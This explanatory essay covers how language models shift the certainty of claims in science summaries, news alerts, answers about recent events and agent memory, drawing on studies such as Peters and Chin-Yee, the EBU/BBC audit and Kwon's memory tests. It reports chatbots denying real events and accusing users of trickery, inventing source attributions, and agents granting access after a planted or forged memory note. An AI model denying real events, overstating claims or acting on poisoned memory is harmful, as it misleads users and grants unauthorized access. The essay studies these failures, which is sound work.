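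This example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), the largest study of the problem. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, from a set of 200 in leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

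They coded a text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, meaning a present-tense claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "75 percent", such as "parental warmth is protective";
- any other result in the present tense;
- a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

All other texts were "restricted". A summary counted as overgeneralized if it was generalized and its source was restricted. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high, with a kappa of at least 0.79.

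In practice, this measure of overgeneralization mostly detects changes of tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations normally are too. Peters and Chin-Yee report how often each kind of change occurred for the four older models, and in all eight conditions the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo changed past to present in 41 of 200 summaries and present to past in 8. Claude 2 changed past to present in 10 and present to past in 13.

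The six newer models, tested in March 2025, summarized the 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how many of their summaries overgeneralized. A dash means the model did not get that prompt.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |
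| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts were already generalized, so a model could broaden the conclusions of at most 80. LLaMA 3.3 did so for nearly nine in ten of those. No condition had more than 7 changes in the other direction.

Most models generalized more when asked for accuracy, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. The prompt in the last column, which included an instruction not to "introduce any inaccuracies", raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 across the abstract summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to what happens when people try not to think of an elephant, but admit this is speculative. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt never defined an inaccuracy, so a phrase such as "coffee does not increase" may well pass for accurate.

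They also found that setting a model's randomness to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent, and they recommend this for important work. Belem and colleagues later found that always taking the most probable word, which is what zero randomness means, increased changes in certainty. The two studies used different models and measures, so a user can't count on the setting to help.

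For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those by human experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. The percentages of summaries with generalized conclusions differed by a smaller factor. If 40 percent of the human summaries had been generalized, for instance, 76 percent of the models' would have been. The comparison left out Claude, which overgeneralized least on the abstracts. Experts who write for other experts are also probably more careful than most journalists or press officers.

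Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, overstates a careful result. It says the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases, but the paper measured broader conclusions, whether or not they were inaccurate, and the 73 percent figure comes from one model with one prompt. The paper's rules would also count the release's title as a generalization because it is in the present tense.

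### Is a broader claim always a mistake?

A broader claim can also be a reasonable interpretation. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study counts every departure from an abstract's wording as an error, even conclusions that many readers would reasonably draw. He argues that abstracts in top medical journals are unusually cautious, and that the discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further. People read a summary partly to learn what a result means, so a summary needs to include some interpretation. In his view, the study measures how closely summaries follow the text but can't distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

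Peters and Chin-Yee concede much of this. They say some generalizations are well supported and necessary, and that they did not assess which ones were. They reply that a person who asks only for a summary should get what the text claims. The present tense is normal in the abstracts themselves, since 88 of the 100 from general science journals already had a generalized conclusion.

Some of the changes, however, are hard to defend as interpretation. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and "safe" goes beyond the abstract's conclusion. Other evidence might support the broader claim, but the summary presents it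 as the result of this trial.

Readers apply a research conclusion less broadly when it is written in the past tense. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people, over half of them with graduate or professional degrees, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", the past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 and a hedge lowered them by 0.30. The past-tense versions were also very slightly more credible, so a summary that keeps the original tense should lose little credibility.

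Psychologists and biomedical researchers took generic statements, such as "statins reduce the risk", to apply to fewer people than laypeople did. A scientist may therefore mean something narrower by such a statement than the public will understand. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek took generics to apply to more people than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a statistically significant finding, 64 percent of people chose "This study suggests that", and only 6 percent chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52 percent of the time, often because it was more direct. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's.

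That experiment did not ask the models to summarize anything, so it is a follow-up rather than a replication. No one seems to have done a full replication on current models. Grawitch tried the original prompts on the 2025 paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. He calls this result anecdotal, and a test on one article is weak evidence.

The best recent evidence comes from a related measure that also partly answers his objection. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that read many documents and write a long report with citations. They collected the evidence for and against each main claim from the documents the report cited. A judge model then scored the claim from 1 to 5 by how far it went beyond that evidence, so a broad claim with broad support does not count as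 an error.

A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading. On four sets of questions, 23 to 32 percent of the claims from two GPT-5.6 models reached that score, as did 45 to 60 percent from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 percent from Gemini Deep Research. One recurring kind of overstatement was "scope expansion", in which a result from a particular setting becomes a general rule, but the scores cover other kinds too. The judge is fairly strict, since a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of its scores of 3 or more in a sample. Even with a large discount for that, current models often claim more than their evidence supports.

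### Real events dismissed as rumor or fiction

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the models lack information about later events unless they can look it up. A model can handle such an event properly by searching for it or by writing that it has no information. Some models have instead written that the event did not happen.

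In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT treated the confirmed event as a rumor. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* reports that it answered, "That didn't happen." Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes more of the answer, which said Maduro was "still in power" and blamed a mix-up with real events that people describe in "dramatic or misleading ways online".

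*Wired* called such answers "expected behavior" because that version of ChatGPT had a September 2024 cutoff. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation. According to *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude also first said that the invasion and capture had not happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, but it then searched the web, found ten news sources and summarized the morning's events correctly. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Google's chatbot also got the story right, and that Perplexity, which is sold as a search tool, did not.

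Search does not always fix the problem either. *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro* (Coleman, 2026), a post on a Microsoft forum, describes a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot four months after the capture. Copilot called the capture fake news, and when Coleman supplied links to news stories and a government site, it responded that the sites were not real. This is one user's account and may be inaccurate.

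Models can make the same error about the current date. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologized once it could go online. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, from a newsletter about AI, describes how its writer asked the same model to edit nonfiction about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning called the material a "purely fictional scenario" with 2025 as the date, but the edited text gave no sign of this.

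These are individual cases, and they don't show how often current models make the error. They do make the faulty inference clear. Let E be an event and A the absence of any report of it in the training data. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the event after taking that absence into account:

P(E | A) / P(not E | A) = [P(A | E) / P(A | not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)]

If a major event had happened before the cutoff, the data would almost certainly include reports of it, so P(A | E) is close to zero and the absence of reports is strong evidence against the event. The data can't include reports of an event after the cutoff, whether or not it happened, so both probabilities in the first bracket are 1 and the odds don't change. In FactBank's terms, a model without other information should treat such an event as uncommitted (Uu), but ChatGPT treated it as certainly not the case (CT−).

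Some suspicion is reasonable when a user says a sitting president has been captured, since that is unlikely in any given week and people do feed chatbots invented news. But a low probability justifies only a search or a statement of doubt, not a denial. Some companies' instructions to their models now address this directly.

The claim that Maduro was "still in power" is also a case of "did" becoming "does", since the training data supported only the statement that he was in power in September 2024. Plans can become outdated in the same way. Suppose a model's training data end in 2024 and include an announcement that Arden will buy Corvo in 2025. Asked about it in 2026, the model might still describe the purchase as upcoming, or assume that it went ahead. From its training data, it can properly say only that in 2024 Arden planned to buy Corvo.

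## What happens in AI-written headlines, alerts and news answers?

English headlines use the present tense for past events and the infinitive for future ones, so "Arden buys Corvo" means the purchase has already happened and "Arden to buy Corvo" means it hasn't. Headlines also leave out small words such as "is" and "has", and often the source. Even a careful editor therefore has less room to show a claim's status in a headline than in an article.

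AI systems now write some of these lines, as well as longer answers to questions about the news. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that on average 20 percent of people surveyed in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) that one in five UK adults use AI tools for this purpose. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

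### What headline grammar leaves out

Regular readers know that "to" in a headline refers to the future, but the word doesn't show how certain the event is. "Arden to buy Corvo" could follow a signed agreement or one analyst's forecast. Missing auxiliary verbs cause a similar problem. Readers of "Corvo sale expected" can easily supply "is", but they can't tell who expects the sale.

Some headlines show a claim's status only through punctuation. British newspapers often put an unproven claim in quotation marks, as in "Arden 'bought Corvo in secret'", and a question mark can serve the same purpose. If a program removes the quotation marks, the allegation reads as fact.

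In October 2014 the *New York Post* ran the headline "Doctor who treated Ebola patients rushed to NYC hospital". The headline omitted "was" and any attribution, although the article attributed the news to "sources". *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (Silverman, 2015) notes that the claim proved true. But people who saw only the headline couldn't tell that it rested on unnamed sources.

### Thirteen words cut to three

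Suppose a newspaper writes, "Two people briefed on the talks said Arden is likely to buy Corvo". The sentence can shrink to a three-word headline in five cuts:

| Version | What this cut removed | What the text now presents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people briefed on the talks said Arden is likely to buy Corvo | nothing yet | a forecast by two insiders |
| Arden likely to buy Corvo, two people say | how the two know, and that there are talks | a forecast by two people who may know nothing |
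| Arden likely to buy Corvo, sources say | the number of people | a forecast by unnamed sources |
| Arden likely to buy Corvo | the sources | the newspaper's own forecast |
| Arden to buy Corvo | the doubt | a plan |
| Arden buys Corvo | the future | a completed purchase |

The third cut removes the sources, so the forecast becomes the newspaper's own. In FactBank's terms, the newspaper was uncommitted about the purchase when it quoted its sources, but now it calls the purchase probable. The last cut saves only two characters but turns a plan into a completed event.

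Lack of space is a poor excuse for the last two versions. "Arden may buy Corvo" has as many words as "Arden to buy Corvo" and is only one character longer. "May" is weaker than "likely", but it leaves open whether the purchase will happen. That matters to investors. Silverman cites a 2014 study of merger rumors in the financial press, which found that they have "large stock price effects".

### Events announced too early

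Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, rewrites a user's missed notifications as a single line. In January 2025, some users of the BBC News app saw an alert that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final the night before, and the final was hours away. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* notes that the rest of the alert, about South Korea and flu, was accurate.

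Littler did win the final later that evening, but the claim was still a mistake when it appeared on people's phones, because nobody could have known the result yet.

Another Apple alert falsely said that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had been arrested, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest in November 2024, but nobody had carried it out.

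Google made a similar error in December 2025, when it was replacing some publishers' headlines with AI-written ones in Discover, its feed of recommended articles. Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good* gives the example "Steam Machine price revealed". The Steam Machine is a gaming computer from Valve, which had not announced a price. In the original headline, the technology site Ars Technica compared the machine to a console and told readers "don't expect it to be priced like one".

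Other well-known failures from the same two products are of a different kind:

| What the reader saw | What had happened | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Littler won the championship | He had won his semi-final | a coming event told as past |
| Netanyahu was under arrest | A court had issued a warrant | an order told as carried out |
| The Steam Machine's price was out | A journalist had predicted that it would cost more than a console | a forecast told as an announcement |
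| Luigi Mangione shot himself | He stood accused of shooting another man | the wrong victim |
| Rafael Nadal came out as gay | The story was about another tennis player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva | the wrong person |
| "AMD beats Nvidia" | One AMD graphics card had outsold all of Nvidia's at one retailer | a narrow result made general |

The Mangione and Nadal alerts were wrong about who did what, or who the story was about. A developer could restore every lost "may" without fixing these errors, because a hedged version such as "Rafael Nadal reportedly comes out as gay" is still about the wrong man.

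The Littler and Netanyahu errors stated as fact something that had not happened, probably because the program dropped an ordinary noun. Removing "semi-final" from "Littler wins PDC World Championship semi-final" makes him the champion, and removing "warrant" from "arrest warrant for Netanyahu" implies that he has been arrested. Neither noun is on any list of hedges, so a check for missing hedges would not catch the change, and an LLM judge that compares only confidence could miss it too.

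Headlines often rely on a single noun to show that an event may not have happened or been proven. In "Arden wins approval for Corvo purchase", that noun is "approval". In other stories it is "bid", "talks" or "draft", and in accusations it is often "charge". If "Corvo director on fraud charge" becomes "Corvo director's fraud", the headline presents the director as guilty before any trial.

Headline tenses can add to the confusion. The alert about Nadal also covered the darts, this time correctly reporting that Littler was due to play Michael van Gerwen. In the alert, Littler "faces" van Gerwen and Nadal "comes out". The first verb refers to a match that evening and the second to something already in the past, so a reader, or a model rewriting such lines, needs some background on the news to tell which is which.

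### How Apple and Google responded

The BBC had already complained to Apple about the Mangione alert, and the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders had called on the company to drop its news summaries. Apple at first declined to comment, but later in January 2025 it switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning about possible errors.

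The news summaries came back that July in a test version of iOS 26, the next iPhone operating system. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, users who switched them on saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The warning is accurate, but it leaves the checking to readers, who can't verify a summary without opening the notifications it was meant to save them from opening.

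It was less clear whether the summaries themselves had improved. *AI summaries reactivated*, from the German technology site heise, reported more strange summaries during the test. About a month after the full release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* was more positive. Its writer had seen about one wrong summary a week under the old system and couldn't recall any since the feature returned. He had also found no new public complaints.

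The feature was still in use in late 2026. Apple released iOS 27 in mid-September (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features you'll use all the time*). Lane (2026) describes the new models behind Apple's summaries in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, a blog post from a company that sells notification software. In Apple's own tests, people preferred the new on-device model to the previous year's more than twice as often as the reverse. Lane adds that Apple has never claimed to have fixed the accuracy of its summaries. A preference test wouldn't show whether they are accurate, since people may prefer a smooth summary that leaves out a word like "warrant".

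A Google spokesperson called the Discover titles "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users", intended to make the details of a topic "easier to digest". The description left open whether Google would make the titles permanent. They carried the label "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", but heise's *Clickbait directly from Google* reports that users saw the label only after clicking on the article preview, and that it did not name Google as the author. Readers could therefore blame the publisher for a title its journalists had not written.

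The titles that heise quotes have only three or four words, so Google's system was probably trying to shorten long headlines. A tight limit makes errors more likely, but the one about the Steam Machine was avoidable, since "Steam Machine price unknown" is no longer than the false title.

### What a list of incidents can't show

These incidents show that such errors occur, but nobody can calculate an error rate from a handful of wrong summaries without knowing how many were correct. Apple's summaries appear on private screens, and the BBC points out that most are probably unique because each phone combines different notifications. Apple has not said how many complaints it has received.

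The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. An alert that names a teenage darts star champion before the final is easy to spot and fun to share. One that changes "Arden may buy Corvo" to "Arden to buy Corvo" looks normal, and few people would take a screenshot of it even if they had read the original. Public incidents may therefore overstate how often summaries make glaring errors and miss most of the subtle ones. Because subtle errors draw so little notice, a month without complaints is only weak evidence that summaries have improved.

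### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

Estimating how often AI assistants get news wrong requires a sample of ordinary answers, good and bad. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, collected one with the BBC and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The study covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

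In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Trump starting a trade war?". Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then checked 2,709 answers for several kinds of problem, rating each answer as having no problems, some problems or significant problems of each kind.

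The table gives the percentage of answers with significant problems, and the lowest and highest figures from individual broadcasters.

| Problem | All answers | Lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any kind | 45 | 26–67 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 14–51 |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20 | 8–40 |
| Missing context | 14 | 4–24 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 1–17 |
| Opinions added by the assistant | 6 | 2–15 |

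(The last row covers only answers that referred to the broadcaster's own material.)

The wide ranges may partly reflect the assistants' weaker performance in some languages, but the EBU also thinks some broadcasters judged more strictly than others. Public broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act. The study's detailed examples make it easier to trust, because readers can check what the journalists objected to.

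### Missing and invented sources

Journalists found significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Some of Gemini's answers had no sources. In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" without a matching link, so readers could not verify the attribution. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini listed causes "according to CBC News" but linked to five sources, none of them from CBC.

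Inventing a source for a claim changes the claim's status as much as leaving the source out, because the claim then looks as if a newsroom had checked it. An invented attribution can also make a news outlet appear to take part in the story it is reporting. In an answer about the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, when SVT had only reported the criticism.

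The wording of the questions may have encouraged this. The EBU suggests that when Gemini was asked for a particular broadcaster's material, it mentioned the broadcaster's name instead of finding its articles. People who ask about the news without naming an outlet might see fewer false attributions, so the 31 percent figure for sourcing may be too high for ordinary use.

### Opinions told as facts

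Six percent of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact, and in these the assistant typically left out whose view it was. Asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot wrote that the United States was imposing tariffs "equivalent to those applied by its trading partners". A Radio-Canada journalist objected that this was the White House's claim, which several economists had disputed. In another answer, Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact.

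In another of the study's examples, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini kept "allegedly" for the salute itself, but added the accusation that the gesture was one of Musk's "appeals" to white supremacists and others, citing a Wikipedia page. The page had attributed this accusation to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde*. Gemini left out both, so the reader couldn't tell who had made the accusation. The journalists classed it as an opinion presented as fact.

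### Why 6 percent is not the rate of lost status

The study has no single figure for answers that misstate a claim's epistemic status, because such errors fall under several headings. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, treats a future event told as past as an error of accuracy. It puts the duty to convey the right level of certainty under context. The main report has examples from all over:

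- Under accuracy, Gemini and ChatGPT each wrote in 2025 as if Trump's re-election were only a possibility. He had won in November 2024.
- Under sourcing, Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin without a source. CBC's journalist commented that nothing about Putin's family is public except "rumours and speculation".
- In a section on over-confidence, Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

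Answers about the earthquake in Myanmar show how an AI assistant can omit a forecast's probability even when it keeps a word like "could". The US Geological Survey's model had given a 35 percent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini wrote that the agency had estimated the death toll "could exceed 10,000", leaving out the probability, which the Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered essential. Perplexity gave the range and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which made the model's early estimate sound like a death count awaiting official confirmation.

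Perplexity also made the same faulty inference that led ChatGPT to deny Maduro's capture. It found nothing about Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, "according to 1tv.ge", he had not made a Nazi salute, although the broadcaster had not said whether he had.

Assistants could have avoided some of these errors by answering "I don't know." But they refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra ones some broadcasters added. A BBC journalist complained that one Gemini answer offered explanations where a plain "we don't know" would have been accurate.

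### Have the assistants improved since?

The BBC had run an earlier round alone, with answers from December 2024, so its results can be compared over six months. The share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent. The share with trouble separating opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 percent, or from about 43 of 362 answers to about 7 of 237. The methods differed slightly, but the change is too large to dismiss. The improvement is also encouraging because the second round used free versions throughout, whereas the first used paid versions of at least three of the four assistants.

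There seems to have been no newer round of the study by mid-2026. When the EBU called in July 2026 for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of their news, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. Those figures describe the assistants of mid-2025, and current ones may well do better, since the study tested models that are now old, with GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini.

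### Do human headline writers do better?

Journalists also write headlines that sound more certain than their articles. Between August and December 2014, Silverman and two colleagues tracked more than 100 online rumors and over 1,500 news articles about them. Many news organizations ran headlines that declared a claim true above articles that treated it as unverified. Silverman calls this "a fundamentally dishonest practice" and says some sites did it to encourage clicks and sharing.

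Other sites kept the doubt in the headline, with words such as "reportedly" or with a question such as "Did a woman have a third breast added?" Silverman argues that such wording still leaves readers misinformed, because a news site that repeats a false rumor gives it an audience and some credibility. His objection to relying on hedges alone is fair. A summary that preserves "reportedly" conveys the rumor's status correctly, but the editor still has to decide whether the rumor deserved a headline.

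Silverman's findings don't show whether people or models do worse. He selected stories because they were rumors. The EBU asked about general news, and the Apple and Google incidents are not a sample. A fair test would have models write headlines for the same articles. In the closest available comparison, on science news, journalists changed a finding's certainty less often than the models did.

A newspaper that overstates a story in its own headline can correct it, and readers know whom to blame. The AI-written alert about Littler appeared under the BBC's name, but the BBC had not written it and could only complain. Its reputation was still at risk. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

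Silverman also found that many sites repeated rumors with little or no checking. They linked to other news sites, which often cited still others, and the chain of links frequently ended at a social media post. Within hours, dozens of sites could carry the same claim, and a reader who saw it on many of them might reasonably have taken it as confirmed.

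## What happens when a claim is rewritten repeatedly or stored in memory?

A language model that rewrites its own or another model's output often has only the latest version, with no link to the original, so it can't restore a "may" or an "according to" that an earlier rewrite dropped. A patient reader of Silverman's rumor sites, by contrast, could often follow the links back to the post where a claim began.

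### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One chain went through Thai and began with a news item about a lorry driver:

| Round | Who paid or received money | What had happened | The sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | a lorry driver paid a fine | slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car | the car was worth £50,000 |
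| 2 | a lorry driver paid a fine | a slab fell off his lorry and damaged a passing car | the car was worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | a bus received a fine | a large rock came off it and made cars swerve | the fine was $50,000 |
| 50 | a bus received compensation | a large rock struck it and caused an explosion | the compensation was $50,000 |
| 100 | a small car received compensation | a large rock hit it and caused an explosion | the compensation was $50,000 |

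By the end, little was left of the original except the number 50,000. But all five versions are plain statements in the past tense, and the last sounds as certain as the first, so a reader couldn't tell from its wording that the claim had changed.

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check how many of the claims in each version were supported by the original. On news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as through French. Chains through German and Dutch also held up fairly well. When each round went through both French and Thai, with the work split randomly between two models, the original supported only about 6 percent of the claims after ten rounds and 4 percent after a hundred, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds.

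With randomness set close to zero, accuracy fell in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter prompt also helped preserve accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues used models with only seven to nine billion parameters, so larger models may lose less accuracy.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long texts became over many rounds of rewriting. The results of a long chain often differed significantly from those of a single rewrite. The paper describes this using attractors, which are states that texts drift toward from different starting points. Attractors were stronger when the task left the model more freedom. The study doesn't seem to have measured certainty.

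Repeated rewriting might also converge on flat assertion. In Belem and colleagues' tests, X-ray sentences kept gaining certainty over five successive paraphrases, though five are too few to confirm convergence. Low randomness made the inflation worse, so it may not protect hedges as it protects facts.

### How an agent remembers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, often with access to other software. It may need something a user mentioned weeks ago, but rereading every old conversation would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore use memory products such as mem0 and LangMem, which condense conversations into short notes. A typical system works like this:

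1. A language model reads the conversation and writes out what it takes to be the lasting facts, each as a sentence that makes sense alone.
2. The system stores each sentence with its embedding.
3. When a new task comes up, the system finds the sentences whose embeddings are closest to the request and adds them to the agent's prompt.
4. The agent acts on those sentences, usually without seeing the original conversation.

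The first step is a summary, so it carries the usual risks of summarizing. An instruction to extract facts also does little to prompt the model to record that something was only a rumor.

The search in the third step doesn't separate rumors from facts either. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) compared several sentences with the flat claim that Alice's clearance is "admin". The version with "reportedly" had a similarity of 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 for a confident paraphrase. An agent looking up Alice's clearance could easily get the rumor.

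### One remark about Alice

In one of Kwon's tests, a user complains about a broken coffee machine and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem as "Alice was promoted to admin last week".

Later, an access-control agent reads the note and receives requests to open files on Alice's behalf. It can grant a request, deny it or pass it to a human. Alice is really a "viewer", so she shouldn't be able to open files that need higher clearance.

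Neither note shows that the claim came from a passing remark in someone's message. The date in mem0's version is useful, but it also makes the claim look like an official personnel record. LangMem's "last week" is worse, because an agent that reads it in August will probably count back from August.

Both products turned all five phrasings of the remark into notes like these. A third store, which kept each message word for word and labeled the speaker, never did. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged and concludes that condensing them removes the hedge, but none of the five contains a hedge, and one begins "Just confirming". The comparison counted notes without an attribution such as "said" or "noted", so it is good evidence that these products drop attributions, but it can't show whether they drop hedges such as "probably".

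A smaller test of Zep, another memory product, did use real hedges. Zep stores facts as a network of links and tries to reconcile new information with old. Given a remark that someone was "probably an admin", it did not record this as an unhedged fact for any of twelve people. But it dropped "rumor has it" in eleven of twelve cases, and a plain attribution in all twelve. Zep also kept the original messages, so an agent could in principle check them. The loss of hearsay markers is consistent with the notes that Kwon examined for FACTWASH, though the same person designed both studies.

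### A promotion that ended

Kwon presents much of this as a security problem, in which an attacker plants one false sentence and waits for an agent to act on it. The case with no attacker is probably more relevant to ordinary users. Someone makes a true remark, the situation changes, and the stored memory is never corrected.

Kwon tested this with conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice has become an admin, and the talk then moves to other topics. In half of them, a later message says she has lost the role. Both products updated their notes, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly granted none of the 16 requests.

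In the other half, Alice lost the role without anyone mentioning it in the conversation. mem0 had stored a note that she had been promoted around June 19 and "is now handling deploys for the team". The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

The summarizer could not have known about a change that nobody mentioned, but it could have avoided "is now", which was true in June and reads as current whenever an agent retrieves the note. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it wrote that Maduro was "still in power". A safer note would be "In June 2026, a user mentioned that Alice had recently become an admin", because the agent could then see how old the claim is and that it came from a conversation.

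Many agents might have granted the requests anyway. Kwon didn't run these conversations through the word-for-word store, but did use it with the planted remark. With the remark stored word for word, four of the five models tested wrongly granted 72 percent of requests, the same rate as with mem0's notes. Only Sonnet 4.6 recognized the remark as weak evidence and made no wrong grants. For the other four, condensing the remark did no measurable harm, because they trusted it even in its original wording.

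### Confidence or source?

Condensing a remark can remove both its source and any doubt it expressed. To test the two effects separately, Kwon skipped the memory products and put notes with different wording directly into the agents' prompts. Each note made the same false claim that Alice was an admin. The table shows the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the note | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
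| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flat claim | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "a user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score of 81 repeats because of how the test is designed. It is the share of requests that an admin may make and a viewer may not, so a model that scored 81 had granted everything the false note would allow. Kwon set the randomness to zero, and the five identical scores in the top row shouldn't count as five independent confirmations. Rerunning three models with more randomness gave much the same pattern.

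Changing "states" to "thinks" reduced wrong grants from nearly the maximum to zero, although a user was the source both times. Kwon concludes that the agents respond to how confidently a claim is worded, not to its source. The figures mostly support this for a named user. They are weaker evidence for the forged "system of record", because the flat claim had already produced every possible wrong grant and no source could have raised the number. A fairer test would attach the forged source to a hedged claim. The result does show that the forged source didn't make the agents suspicious, which is already a security problem.

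When Alice was an admin but a confidently worded note listed her as a viewer, all three models tested denied every request she was entitled to make, so they weren't simply inclined to approve requests.

Hedges worked less well in a second task, where an agent approved expenses against a remembered budget that was too high. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 38 percent of requests when the note gave a flat figure and 33 percent when it said "probably around" that figure. "Around" signals an approximate amount, so the model may have taken the whole phrase to mean that the figure was rounded.

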